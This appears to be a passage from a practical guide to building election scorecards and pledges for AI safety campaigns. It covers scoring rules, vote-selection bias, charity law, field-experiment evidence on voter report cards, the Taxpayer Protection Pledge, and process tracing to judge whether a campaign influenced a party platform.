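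Vague support is also hard to score. The small Australian Values Party told Vinnies that it agreed with the charity's positions, and the independent MP Helen Haines supported some requests only in principle. Vinnies reported both replies separately from its main table because they weren't detailed enough to assess against every request. This was stricter than marking the Australian Values Party as supporting every request because of one sentence of general agreement.

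Two people should code each answer separately, ideally from copies with the party names removed, and a third should settle disagreements. This is worth doing even for a short scorecard, because researchers who looked for pledges in a Canadian manifesto often disagreed about what counted as one.

### What to do about silence

Suppose party P says yes to three of the five questions and ignores two, while party Q says yes to four and no to one.

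| Treatment of silence | Party P | Party Q |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3/3 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Give half a point | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Count it as a failure | 3/5 = 60% | 4/5 = 80% |

Whether P beats Q depends on how many points a silence earns, a rule most readers will never look up. If each silence earns *w* points, P scores (3 + 2*w*)/5, so it beats Q when *w* is more than one half, ties when *w* is one half and loses when *w* is less.

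Each rule also gives parties a different incentive. If the organiser leaves unanswered questions out of the score, a party can get 100% by answering only the questions it likes. Q would have scored higher by skipping the question on which it disagreed. If silence counts as failure, a party that opposes a policy gets the same score whether it says so or stays silent, so voters may never learn of its opposition. This rule can also penalise small parties that support everything on the list but have nobody to fill in the form.

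The Australian Medical Association's (AMA) *2025 Federal Election Health Report Card* (2025) used traffic lights. Red meant either that a party had made no commitment or that its policy conflicted with the AMA's, so readers can't tell which from the colour alone. ASVA has a question mark for insufficient information, but its D to F grades cover both opposition and "inadequate engagement". A candidate who ignores an email could receive either a question mark or a grade in the D to F range, so the alliance will need a stricter definition.

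Australians for AI Safety gave Labor and the Coalition question marks, which was fairer than giving them crosses. But the same question mark could mean that a party never replied, replied vaguely or refused to answer. The Climate Council's *Election policy scorecard* describes gaps in words, such as "No clear policies", which take up little more space than a symbol.

Publishing the counts is probably the best solution. Party P has three yeses, no noes and two unanswered questions, while Party Q has four yeses and one no. If the organiser needs a percentage, they can give P a range of 60% to 100%, depending on how it would have answered the other two questions. Q's 80% falls inside that range, so the evidence doesn't show which party is more supportive.

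Missed votes raise the same problem in scorecards based on voting records. The League of Conservation Voters (LCV), an American environmental group, counts absences against legislators unless it excuses them. In LCV's *National Environmental Scorecard 2025*, Senator Adam Schiff sided with LCV in every vote he cast. He missed one vote, and LCV counted it against him even though he put a statement in the official record saying how he would have voted. He scored 97%, the same as Senator Angela Alsobrooks, who voted against LCV's position once. LCV excused her only absence because of a medical emergency.

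LCV's rule is easy to apply and encourages legislators to turn up. But anyone who reads the scores as a measure of environmental views would conclude that Schiff and Alsobrooks had the same record.

### Setting the grades

By this stage the organiser has a table of coded answers, and has to decide whether to summarise them further. These six designs summarise them in quite different ways:

| Scorecard | What it rates | Marks | Missing information |
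|---|---|---|---|
| Australians for AI Safety | Support for two policies | Tick or question mark | Question mark |
| AI Safety Voter Alliance | Candidates' positions, and later their votes | A to F | Question mark, or possibly D to F |
| Climate Council | Policies and past votes on six actions | "Harmful", "right direction" or "strong" | Described in words |
| AMA | Election promises under five headings | Green, orange or red | Red |
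| Australian Conservation Foundation | Survey answers, policies and votes | Points | Filled in from public statements |
| LCV | Recorded votes | 0 to 100% | Unexcused absence counts against |

A single grade is easy to remember and put in a headline, but it hides disagreements about what matters. The Climate Council's one-page table has no formula for combining its six rows into one word. The AMA printed the parties' promises, often with their cost, alongside its colours, so a reader who cares mainly about dental care can ignore the colours and compare the policies.

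Points make the calculation visible, but somebody still has to choose the weights. The Australian Conservation Foundation gave each outcome three to five points according to its own priorities. Suppose an organiser scores P and Q this way, counting silence as failure, and P promised independent tests while Q refused them. If that question is worth five points and the other four are worth three each, P scores 11/17, or 65%, and Q scores 12/17, or 71%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to six. If the tests were worth seven points, P would score higher.

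A campaign can reasonably give some policies more weight than others. But it should also publish the unweighted scores, and say so if the weighting changes the ranking.

### How a choice of votes exaggerates differences

In *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992), the political scientist James Snyder examined how ratings based on selected votes can make legislators look more extreme than they are.

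A legislator's support for AI regulation can be pictured as a point on a scale from 0 to 100. Each vote has a cutpoint, the place on the scale that divides legislators who vote yes from those who vote no. Stricter bills have higher cutpoints. If a group scores ten votes with cutpoints at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, a legislator at 40 backs four bills and gets 40%, while one at 60 backs six and gets 60%, so their scores match their positions on the scale. If all ten cutpoints lie between 45 and 55, the same legislators get 0% and 100%, even though their views haven't changed.

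Groups can choose votes like these without bad motives. LCV asks about two dozen experts to pick votes that presented "a real choice", and it rarely includes votes on which everyone agreed. The criteria in LCV (2026) include the margin of the vote. Choosing contested votes makes sense if the aim is to tell friends from opponents. But in a parliament where parties vote as blocs, those votes will often divide legislators along the same party lines.

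Some choices about which votes to count are harder to defend. *Pick Your Poison* (Kisaalita, 2020) describes how the American Conservative Union rated senators in 2017. The Senate took four votes in the process of confirming Neil Gorsuch to the Supreme Court. Three Democrats, Joe Manchin, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Donnelly, sided with the Republicans on three of them. The group counted only the fourth, in which every senator voted with their own party. For the year, it scored Manchin at 8% and the other two at 0%, and placed all three in the "Coalition of the Radical Left".

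The lowest-scoring Republican, Susan Collins, got 48%, which put her 40 points from Manchin. A standard academic measure, which uses far more of the senators' votes, put them only 0.053 apart on a scale from −1 to 1.

Kisaalita also found that random samples of 25 votes were enough to rank legislators consistently with the full record, so a group that wants a short general rating could draw its votes at random. This won't work for AI, because no legislature is likely to have 25 recorded votes on frontier models, and a random sample of all votes would measure legislators' general politics. An issue scorecard may also end up measuring general politics, since Kisaalita found that votes on education ranked members of Congress in much the same order as votes on everything else.

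Another remedy is to correct the scores afterwards. *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings* (Herron, 2000) presents a statistical adjustment that, in simulations, brought ratings closer to legislators' underlying preferences. A small campaign with six votes to score would do better to list them without a percentage.

The same distortion can affect questionnaires. A question that splits six parties evenly distinguishes the most pairs of parties, but if the same three parties say yes every time, five such questions give no more information than one. The organiser needs a mixture of mild and demanding questions, so that a party that would accept incident reports but not a power to halt deployments scores in the middle.

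Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Collins got 8% from LCV for the 2023–24 Congress and 31% for 2025. She may have become more sympathetic to environmentalists, but LCV was also scoring different votes. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, warn that the scales behind such ratings "can shift and stretch" when the votes change, and offer an index to correct for it. Comparison is easier for a campaign that uses questionnaires, because it can repeat a few questions word for word at every election.

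### When one side gets all the ticks

On LCV's 2025 scorecard, Democratic leaders averaged 97% in the Senate and 99% in the House, while Republican leaders averaged 2% and 0%. In all, 118 Democrats scored 100%, according to E&E News' *Greens look to midterms with congressional scorecard*. These figures may describe Congress fairly, but they also give a Republican voter reason to see the environment as the other party's issue.

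The choice of votes adds to this impression. LCV scored votes on federal workers' bargaining rights and on Pam Bondi's appointment as attorney general. It regards democracy and worker protection as part of its work, but a Republican who cares about rivers might not accept that reasoning. In an interview summarised in *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann, 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson says that American interest groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to unite their partisan coalitions. This may lose them the broader support they need to pass laws.

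A scorecard's language, and the language used to promote it, also matter. LCV describes its scorecard as "objective, factual information", but calls the Republicans' main budget law the "Big Ugly Bill" and counts the vote on it twice. In the press release for its scorecard, *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2025), the Climate Council described the Coalition as "allergic to anything that actually cuts climate pollution". A Coalition adviser who read that would have little reason to answer next year's questions.

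A change of staff can affect how impartial a scorecard looks. Adam Bandt led the Greens during the 2025 election campaign, when the Australian Conservation Foundation rated them and other parties on its scorecard. He joined the foundation after the election, and the scorecard page now carries his authorisation.

AI campaigners still have a chance to avoid this, since AI safety isn't yet tied to one party. They can leave out unrelated issues and include questions that appeal to different parties, such as tests for biological weapons risks alongside liability for harm to consumers. They can also ask people from several parties to check the draft questions for loaded wording. Another option is to compare politicians with their own colleagues. mySociety compares each MP with members of the same party who could take part in the same votes, which shows when an MP departs from the party line. On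 an AI scorecard, this would give credit to a conservative who supports independent tests when most of their party doesn't.

Organisers should not choose questions to produce a tie, which would be as misleading as choosing them to favour one party. If one party opposes every policy on a fair list, the scorecard has to show that.

### Checking, publishing and correcting

The Australian Conservation Foundation sent interim scores to parties and candidates so that they could supply more information before it settled the final ones. Sharing interim scores catches mistakes and gives parties that haven't responded another reason to reply. The organiser should send each party its draft entry, the evidence behind each mark and a deadline, and should accept new evidence but not requests to change the marking rules. If a party adopts a policy at this point to improve its score, the organiser should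 keep the dated emails, because they would be better evidence of the scorecard's influence than a campaigner's account after the election.

The AMA included announcements up to 28 April 2025, five days before polling day, so its table covered promises from late in the campaign but was finished too late for people who voted early. A campaign could reach early voters too by publishing a first version when early voting opens and updating it once, with the date on each version.

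Every mark should link to its source. ASVA promises that each release will come with a short document listing its data sources and criteria. Giving readers something to do also helps. Australians for AI Safety provided a tool for emailing local candidates who had a question mark because they hadn't stated a position. LCV offers phone scripts for thanking high scorers and complaining to low ones.

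People may keep sharing an image of the old table after the organiser has corrected a mistake on the website, so the image should carry a date and the address of the current version. mySociety's public log of changes to its voting summaries is a good model for recording corrections. If a party was wrongly given a cross, the organiser should announce the correction to the same journalists and supporters who received the original.

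### What charities may publish

Charities in the United States, Britain and Australia may campaign on issues, but not for or against a party or candidate. The three countries define partisan campaigning differently, and Australian charities have the most freedom to publish scorecards.

An American charity with 501(c)(3) tax-exempt status may not take part in an election campaign for or against any candidate. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applied this rule to voter guides in Revenue Ruling 78-248 (1978). It accepted a guide that reported all the candidates' answers to unbiased questions on a wide range of subjects. It rejected a guide to incumbents' votes on land conservation that a charity distributed widely during a campaign. That guide was factual and endorsed nobody, but the IRS took its focus on one concern as a sign that it was not neutral voter education. A scorecard about AI alone,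 published just before an election, looks uncomfortably similar to the rejected guide.

Groups registered under section 501(c)(4), such as LCV, can support candidates as long as this isn't their main activity. American organisers should get legal advice before showing candidates a draft, since federal election law restricts coordination between campaigns and outside groups.

In England and Wales, the Charity Commission allows charities to campaign for policies that further their charitable purposes. Its election guidance has warned them not to compare their own views explicitly with those of parties or candidates, so it is risky for a charity to publish ticks and crosses against its own demands. Printing every party's answers in full, without marks, would be safer. A charity also could not ask supporters to pledge to vote, or withhold their vote, as it recommends. ASVA, which describes itself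 as non-charitable, asks its supporters for this pledge.

British electoral law can also apply to groups that aren't charities. It covers spending on public material that people could reasonably regard as intended to influence how they vote. Under the Elections Act 2022, a group must notify the Electoral Commission before it spends more than £10,000 on such material in the regulated period, which is normally the year before a general election. A much lower limit applies to spending for or against a particular candidate.

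Australia's Charities Act 2013 bars charities from having the purpose of promoting or opposing a party or candidate, but under the Act, this ban does not cover comparing and ranking parties' policies. The Australian Conservation Foundation, a registered charity, tells readers that its scorecard measures policies and is not an endorsement. Electoral material must also name the person who authorised it, so the foundation and the Climate Council both print an authorisation line. Groups that spend above a legal threshold on an election must report their spending, and a law passed in 2025 provides for caps on what they can spend.

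Thresholds and deadlines change, so an organiser should check the regulators' current guidance before sending the questionnaire. The rules may determine which organisation can put its name on the scorecard.

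## What scorecards and pledges do to voters and candidates

A scorecard can pressure a party by changing votes or by making politicians expect that it will. Politicians may react to a rating that few voters have seen if they fear a newspaper or a rival will spread it. So a scorecard may still be useful even if it doesn't change votes, and a party's hurried reply to a questionnaire doesn't show that any voters cared.

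No one appears to have published a randomised trial of an AI safety scorecard. Many of the best experiments on other scorecards took place in poorer democracies, and most of those scorecards rated politicians' honesty or effort. Nearly all voters want an honest, hard-working representative, but they disagree about policy, so an AI scorecard, which rates policy positions, would probably influence voters less.

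### Report cards for voters

One of the more encouraging results comes from Delhi's November 2008 state election. For *Do Informed Voters Make Better Choices?* (2011), Banerjee, Kumar and colleagues worked with a charity and a newspaper that published report cards on local legislators. Each card gave the legislator's attendance record and spending on local projects, and the main candidates' wealth, education and criminal charges. About ten days before the vote, charity workers left free copies on doorsteps in 200 randomly chosen slum areas, while another 575 areas received none.

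Turnout was 59.5% in areas that received newspapers and 57.5% elsewhere. Incumbents did no better or worse on average, but the best performer's vote share was 6.9% higher where people had the report card.

Voters responded to facts that affected them directly. A legislator who had attended the latest meetings of the committees on subsidised food shops and policing gained over seven percentage points compared with one who had missed both. Attendance in the legislature made no difference. Voters also rewarded spending in slums. The cards didn't show how much of the money went there, so voters had presumably compared the totals with what they could see in their own streets. But the experiment covered only ten incumbents, so these patterns could partly reflect the peculiarities of a few politicians.

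In Uganda, a larger scorecard had much less effect. Humphreys and Weinstein (*Policing Politicians*, 2012) helped a local organisation grade all 319 elected members of parliament (MPs) on their work in parliament and in their constituencies. When interviewers explained the grades to voters face to face, the voters temporarily changed their minds in the expected direction. For example, people who had thought poorly of an MP with good grades became more favourable towards that MP.

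The researchers also randomly chose 147 MPs whose constituents would discuss the grades at public workshops. Workshops took place for 119 of them, with about 120 people at each. In the month before the 2011 election, the local organisation delivered nearly 60,000 fliers. Humphreys and Weinstein found no evidence that any of this affected MPs' chances of re-election.

Some MPs told local officials not to cooperate, or sent the police to stop a workshop. Others came to the workshops, or sent a representative, and gave their own account of the grades. People in areas with workshops were more likely to have heard of the scorecard, but they generally knew no more about their own MP's performance.

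The strongest evidence comes from the Metaketa Initiative, in which independent research teams ran coordinated trials. *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (Dunning, Grossman and colleagues, 2019) pools data on 24,007 people from six trials in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. A seventh trial, in India, was not completed. The teams agreed on their analysis before seeing any data and committed to publishing the results whatever they were.

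In each trial, a random group of voters privately received a flyer, text message or video about the incumbent's record within two months of an election. Most teams had first asked voters what they believed about that record. The researchers counted the information as good news if it was better than the voter had expected and bad news if it was worse. (If it matched expectations, it was good news only when the incumbent's performance was above the median.)

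| Information | Change in support for the incumbent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +0.62 percentage points | −1.95 to 3.19 |
| Bad news | +0.36 percentage points | −2.80 to 3.51 |

Neither effect is distinguishable from zero. Dunning and colleagues then analysed the data in 18,886 different ways, and fewer than 1% of the results for vote choice were statistically significant. However, the trials could reliably detect only effects of about five votes in a hundred or more. The results therefore rule out a large effect from this kind of scorecard, but an effect of one or two votes in a hundred could still decide a close seat.

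Evidence from richer countries is no more encouraging. Using 49 field experiments in the United States, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated that campaign contact has, on average, almost no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections.

### Why the results differ

In the Metaketa trials, voters' beliefs about politicians' performance were almost unrelated to the information they later received. The correlation was only 0.053, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Voters therefore had plenty to learn, but the information didn't change their opinion of the politicians' integrity or effort. In some trials, many people seem not to have understood it.

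An AI scorecard could easily fail in the same way. Few people would already know that a party has no policy on independent tests of frontier models, but voters may not see how this affects them. Delhi's voters ignored attendance in the legislature, probably because it seemed just as remote. Explaining each policy through an incident people have heard of might help, although no trial has tested this for AI.

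It may also matter whether people know their neighbours received the same information. Three of the Metaketa teams delivered it in public as well as in private. Good news delivered in public had a large positive effect on support for incumbents, though this came mostly from one trial. In Delhi, people knew the report card was in a newspaper, and the charity held public readings. The charity also distributed pamphlets urging people to use the report cards, so the experiment can't show how much the newspaper contributed by itself.

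Timing could explain part of the difference. Voters in Delhi got their report cards shortly before the election, while the Ugandan workshops took place between 2008 and 2010 for an election in 2011. If opinions revert as quickly as they did after the Ugandan interviews, a scorecard for voters should come out just before they vote. That is much too late to influence a manifesto, so a campaign that wants to influence both needs to publish at least twice.

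A rating is also more informative when voters can't guess it from the party label. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* reports a 2006 survey about American senators' positions on seven prominent votes. The people most interested in politics were the most likely to know their senator's position when she had voted with her party, and the most likely to get it wrong when she had voted against it. A scorecard could correct this mistake by drawing attention to politicians who break with their party. AI safety scorecards have an advantage here because the parties don't yet have well-known positions on the issue that voters could guess from.

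### Voters who misread the rater

Voters can learn from the rating of a group they oppose only if they know what the group stands for. Political scientists used to assume that such a rating is as useful to voters as one from a group they support. For example, a voter who wants strict rules for AI companies would see that an industry group had given her representative 100% and conclude that he disagreed with her.

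In *Heuristic Projection* (2023), Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz asked 3,178 Americans to place some of the 45 US interest groups with the largest campaign receipts on a scale from liberal to conservative. About 40% of the answers were "don't know", and people tended to assume that the groups shared their own views. Liberals were more likely to call a conservative group liberal or moderate than to call it conservative. Conservatives made the same mistake about liberal groups.

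In two further surveys of almost 4,000 people each, the researchers showed participants a real group's rating of their own member of Congress and asked them to guess how that member had voted. The ratings hardly improved their guesses. Accuracy on the relevant vote fell by 0.3 percentage points in one survey and rose by 1.7 in the other, and only the rise was statistically significant.

But the ratings did change what people thought of the politician. In the original survey, participants who saw a high rating instead of a low one believed their representative agreed with them on 0.36 more votes, out of the eight or nine they were asked about. They also became more supportive of the representative, whether or not they agreed with the group. Broockman and colleagues caution that these were survey experiments and that the effects might not hold in a real campaign, where opponents can explain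 what a group wants.

If the effects do survive, almost any high rating helps a politician. This helps an AI safety group reward its allies, since even voters who have never heard of the group may count its approval in a candidate's favor. But it works equally well for an industry group with a reassuring name. A candidate who scores badly on a demanding AI safety scorecard could advertise a perfect score on an easier one, and few voters would know it was easier.

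The simplest way to keep voters from misreading a score is to print the policy next to it. For example, "Voted against compulsory incident reports" is harder to misread than "20% from the AI Safety Alliance".

Voting advice websites avoid the problem in another way. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, for example, users say whether they agree with a series of policy statements, and the site shows how closely each party's answers match theirs. Users don't need to know what any interest group thinks. But people who use such sites tend to be interested in politics already, so comparing them with non-users can make the sites look more influential than they are. To avoid this bias, Simon Munzert and colleagues encouraged a random group of Germans to use the Wahl-O-Mat before the 2017 federal election. They found no clear effect on turnout or vote choice.

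A campaign might still benefit from persuading such a site to include a statement about AI. Parties that want to appear on the site must answer every statement, so the campaign would get a written position from each of them without chasing replies.

### Politicians who move first

Researchers returned to Delhi to study how politicians act when they know a rating is coming. *Public Information is an Incentive for Politicians* (Banerjee, Enevoldsen et al., 2020) describes an experiment in 240 of the city's 272 wards. In 2010, two years before the city elections, the researchers told a random group of councillors that a leading newspaper would report on their performance a month before the vote.

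The councillors had plenty of room to improve. Nearly 70% of slum residents named drains and sewage as a problem, but councillors spent only 16% of their local funds on them. They spent 54% on roads, which only 2% of residents complained about.

In wards with many slums, councillors who had received the warning shifted their spending towards what poor residents wanted by 0.62 standard deviations. They also attended more meetings. In a separate test, researchers privately gave some councillors audits of the toilets and rubbish collection in their wards but never published the results. Sanitation didn't improve, so the warned councillors seem to have responded to the prospect of publicity rather than the information itself.

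Party officials used the report cards too. Because of a quota for women, about a third of the incumbents could not stand again in their own wards, and their parties had to decide whether to nominate them elsewhere. Among these councillors in the report-card group, those whose spending was one standard deviation more favourable to the poor were 13 percentage points more likely to be nominated elsewhere and 23 points more likely to win a seat. For councillors who could stand again in their own wards, a good report card did not help them win the nomination. The researchers suggest this is because a public rating is most valuable to a party when it has to introduce a candidate to voters who don't know them.

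If this is right, a new candidate may want an AI safety group's tick more than an established MP does. The people who select candidates are also worth reaching, since there are far fewer of them than voters.

Advance warning doesn't always improve politicians' performance. Ugandan MPs knew about the planned workshops well in advance, but Humphreys and Weinstein found no sign that those selected for workshops performed better. Another experiment in Uganda suggests that this may be because politicians in safe seats have little to lose from a bad grade. *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (Grossman and Michelitch, 2016) tested scorecards for local politicians, about 400 of them in 20 districts according to EGAP's *Strengthening Local Political Accountability Through Information in Uganda*. Performance improved when the organisers took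 the scorecards to constituents, but only in competitive constituencies.

American politicians have also responded to a warning. In the months before the November 2012 election, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler wrote to randomly chosen state legislators in nine states where the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had a local affiliate. The letters warned that getting caught in a falsehood could hurt a legislator's chances of re-election, and added that lying endangers a politician's career only if somebody exposes it (Poynter, 2013). Some other legislators received a letter that said only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements.

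Nyhan and Reifler's *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) found that legislators who received warning letters were substantially less likely to get a negative rating from PolitiFact or have their accuracy questioned in public. That is a large effect for a few letters, but the legislators only had to take more care over what they said. A promise to regulate frontier AI could cost a candidate donations or put them at odds with their own party.

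An AI campaign could copy this design cheaply. It would send every candidate the same questionnaire, but tell only a random half that their local newspaper had agreed to print the answers. If more of that half replied, or more of them said yes, the campaign would know that the threat of publicity had worked. (It would have to print the other candidates' answers as well, or the scorecard would be unfair.)

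### What a signature adds

A candidate can answer a questionnaire and disregard it a year later. In an abstract quoted by The American Prospect (2012), Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling argue that a formal pledge helps interest groups hold politicians to their promises, because breaking a pledge hurts a politician more than quietly changing their mind. Earlier scholars had described two other methods. A group can look for politicians who already believe in its cause, or it can deal with the same politicians repeatedly, so that those who break their promises lose its support next time.

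In simplified form, a politician has a reason to keep a promise if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is what they would gain by breaking it, *L* is what they would lose if people found out, and *p* is the probability that people do. Suppose that dropping an AI promise would bring in donations worth 300 votes, and that exposure would cost 1,000 votes. The politician should keep the promise if the chance of exposure is above 30%. If only 200 people would change their vote over it, the politician can safely break the promise even if everybody finds out. A signature may raise *L*, and a scorecard at the next election raises *p*, but neither will do much if voters don't care.

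The best-known example is the Taxpayer Protection Pledge, which Grover Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, has been asking candidates to sign since the 1980s. Candidates for Congress who sign it promise to oppose increases in income tax rates, and to oppose any net cut in tax deductions and credits unless lower rates make up for it. By 2012, nearly every Republican in Congress had signed.

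Republicans had seen what could happen to someone who broke such a promise. George H. W. Bush campaigned for president in 1988 on "no new taxes", then agreed to tax increases in 1990. Pat Buchanan ran against him in the 1992 Republican primaries and criticized him for it. Bush won the nomination but lost the presidency. The economy had been weak and a third candidate, Ross Perot, took almost a fifth of the vote, so taxes may not have decided the result. But a reasonable fear that breaking the pledge might end their career can be enough to deter a politician.

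Money makes the threat more believable. The Club for Growth, a separate group that favours low taxes, raises money for primary challengers to Republicans whom it considers too willing to tax and spend. In 2004 it backed Pat Toomey against Senator Arlen Specter, who won the primary by less than two percentage points. Specter left the party in 2009, when he faced Toomey again. The Club objected to much more than Specter's position on one pledge, but its campaigns showed Republicans in safe seats that they could still lose a primary.

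Norquist has also interpreted the pledge flexibly when he needed to. A set of tax cuts expired at midnight on 31 December 2012. The next day, 85 House Republicans voted for a bill that restored most of the cuts but left the top rate higher than it had been in 2012. Norquist said they hadn't broken the pledge, because taxes had already gone up and the bill brought them down. A stricter ruling would have put him at odds with many of the pledge's signers.

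It is hard to tell how much the pledge changed votes on taxes, because most signers already opposed tax increases. Those who kept the pledge may have voted the same way without it. The best evidence would come from signers who wanted to raise taxes but held back because they had signed, and politicians rarely admit to this.

### Would an AI safety rating bind anyone?

The tax pledge comes from a group politicians know and concerns an issue many Republican primary voters care about. Anyone can check signers' votes, and those who break the pledge can expect a penalty. An AI safety scorecard is weaker in nearly all these respects, though its makers can improve each one.

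Politicians and journalists need to have heard of the group. Australians for AI Safety and Britain's AI Safety Voter Alliance are both young, and many Americans can't place even their country's biggest lobby groups. Building a reputation like Norquist's would take years. In the meantime, a campaign could publish jointly with a well-known organisation, such as a consumer group or a newspaper. Delhi's councillors, for example, responded to a warning about a newspaper's report.

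Voters who care enough are harder to find. Large majorities support AI safety measures in polls, but few people seem to choose a party on that basis. A small group could still matter if its members live in closely fought seats. If the AI Safety Voter Alliance persuaded 5,000 people to vote as it recommends, they would average fewer than eight per constituency across Britain's 650, but 100 per constituency if they all lived in 50 closely fought ones. Labour won Hendon by 15 votes in 2024. The Ugandan results also suggest concentrating on competitive seats, although a party leader who writes the manifesto may hold a safe one.

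The penalty also has to be believable. A politician who breaks the tax pledge may face a well-funded primary opponent, whereas one who ignores an AI questionnaire usually just gets a question mark on the scorecard. In the United States, AI companies and their investors can also spend far more than most safety groups. In other countries, campaigners could tell local party members, who often help choose candidates, which politicians refused to answer. Campaigners should threaten only penalties they can impose, because a party that discovers a threat was empty will take the next scorecard less seriously.

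Campaigners have the most control over whether anyone can check a promise later, because they can ask for a specific action with a date. They should also decide and publish in advance what would count as breaking the promise. Otherwise, if a party promises independent tests and then accepts a company's invitation to inspect the company's own results, the campaign will have to improvise, as Norquist did.

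A candidate who signs Norquist's tax pledge can keep it by voting against tax increases, whatever the rest of Congress does. Most AI safety demands are for new laws or institutions, which no legislator can deliver alone. If a bill fails, legislators who said they supported it can blame their colleagues, and a scorecard can't easily show which of them tried to pass it. The closest equivalent to the tax pledge would be a promise to vote against any federal law that stops US states from regulating AI. A single legislator could keep that promise, and one recorded vote would show whether they had.

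In Britain and Australia, where parties vote as blocs, an ordinary MP's signature matters less. It may still help inside the party, because a leader who wants to drop the policy would have to ask colleagues to go back on something they had signed. But this doesn't always prevent a reversal. Liberal Democrat candidates in Britain individually signed a students' union pledge to vote against higher university tuition fees, and many of them voted for the increase in December 2010 anyway. The increase stayed in place, and the party fell from 57 seats to eight at the next election, in 2015, though fees were only one of its problems by then.

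## How to tell whether a campaign changed a platform

Suppose a group writes to a party in March to ask for an AI safety institute, and in September the party's platform promises one. The timing alone doesn't show that the letter worked, because the party could have made the same promise without anyone there reading it. The letter may have worked, and the group will want to tell its donors that it did.

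### Other reasons for a promise

The party may have planned the promise before the campaign asked for it. Parties often draft in private, so outsiders who first see a sentence in September don't know whether a spokesperson wrote it in January. Other groups, such as a union with conference delegates, may have asked for the same thing. Or an accident may have alarmed the leadership.

Campaigners also tend to ask for things they can get. The organisers of Australia's 2025 scorecard sensibly chose realistic demands, but parties are more likely to adopt realistic demands even without a campaign.

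The more demands a group makes, the more likely it is that a platform will match one by chance. A group that puts five demands to each of four parties has 20 chances of a match. If each had a 10% chance of being adopted anyway, independently of the others, the group would see at least one adopted about 88% of the time without influencing anybody.

Even a well-run campaign may owe its result to luck. A Stanford Social Innovation Review article on evaluating advocacy compares two long and expensive American campaigns, one for health care reform and one for limits on carbon emissions. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. The article suggests that the difference may have been mainly "dumb luck", in which case it would be a mistake to copy the winners' tactics just because they won.

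### Collecting the texts and the suspects

An evaluator should start by saving the party's previous platform, any consultation drafts and the final text, with the date of each. Speeches and questionnaire answers should be saved too, because a party may have taken the position long before adding it to the platform. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, recommends starting with a timeline or a good narrative, because explaining a change requires first describing the situation at each step. The timeline should begin when someone in the party first heard the demand, which may be well before the letter was public.

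A comparison of texts will miss one kind of success. If a campaign persuades a party not to delete a promise, the old and new platforms look the same. This may be common, since groups seem to be better at stopping changes than at winning them. In a statistical study discussed in Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), interest groups got their way 74% of the time when they opposed a change in policy, but only slightly more than half the time when they wanted one. (These figures show how often groups got what they wanted, which is not the same as how often they caused it.)

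The next job is to list every plausible cause and work out what each should have left behind.

| Possible cause | What it should have left behind |
|---|---|
| The campaign persuaded the drafters | The promise enters the drafts after the letter arrives, and a drafter remembers using it |
| The party had already planned it | A draft, speech or costing from before the letter |
| Another group won it | Wording closer to that group's submission, or an amendment from its delegates |
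| An accident prompted it | A change within days of the accident, and similar changes in parties that nobody lobbied |
| A rival party's promise prompted it | Drafters' notes or private polling about the rival |

When a party's platform and a campaign use the same wording, both may have copied it from somewhere else. The phrase "AI safety institute" is poor evidence of a campaign's influence, since similar words had already appeared in the Seoul Declaration. An unusual detail, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to a particular regulator, would be stronger evidence, unless an existing law has the same deadline.

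Rival explanations don't always exclude each other, a point that Collier, in a 2019 addendum to his article, credits to the political scientist Sherry Zaks. For instance, an accident may have made the leadership want a policy on AI, and the letter may have given them one.

### The hoop test and the smoking gun

Process tracing means checking for these traces to judge what caused a single outcome. Some traces are much more informative than others, and political scientists have names for the main types of test.

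An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing doesn't prove the explanation. If the letter caused the promise, the drafters must have known about the demand before they settled the text. A dated draft that contained the promise before anyone in the party had heard from the campaign would rule the letter out. If the letter came first, it remains a possible cause, along with anything else that preceded the promise.

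Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports the explanation that a campaign changed a platform, but failing one weakens it only slightly. An example would be an email in which a manifesto drafter attaches the letter and writes, "We have nothing on this, so use their second paragraph." Most campaigns that influenced a party will never find such an email, because drafters work in confidence and settle a lot by phone.

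A case from Uganda shows why dates matter. In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority agreed to double local communities' share of the fee for a gorilla-watching permit, from US$5 to US$10. A network of conservation groups had been pressing for a larger share, but its policy brief asking for exactly this increase was published in February 2015, four months after the decision, according to the catalogue of the research institute IIED (2015). The published brief therefore fails the hoop test, but this doesn't rule out the network's influence, because it could have made the same argument earlier in meetings, research or a draft of the brief.

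Collier describes two other tests. A straw-in-the-wind test, the weakest type, makes an explanation slightly more or less plausible. A meeting between the campaign and the party's technology spokesperson would be this kind of evidence. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. A single piece of evidence rarely does this, but several weaker pieces together sometimes can. In Collier's example, Sherlock Holmes rules out the human suspects in a racehorse trainer's death and concludes that the horse killed him.

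Elimination is riskier in politics, where the evaluator can't be sure that the real cause is on the list. Deciding which type of test a piece of evidence meets can also be a matter of judgement. The dead trainer was carrying a surgical knife. Collier treats it as a smoking gun for the trainer's plan to injure the horse if carrying such a knife is extremely unusual, and as a straw in the wind if it is only a little odd. Similarly, how strongly a sentence found in both a letter and a platform suggests influence depends on how unusual the wording is.

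It also helps to look for side effects. If a letter impressed a party's spokesperson, she may have used its other arguments in speeches or asked the signers to brief her colleagues. Such actions would make the letter's influence more believable, even though they wouldn't themselves have put the promise in the platform.

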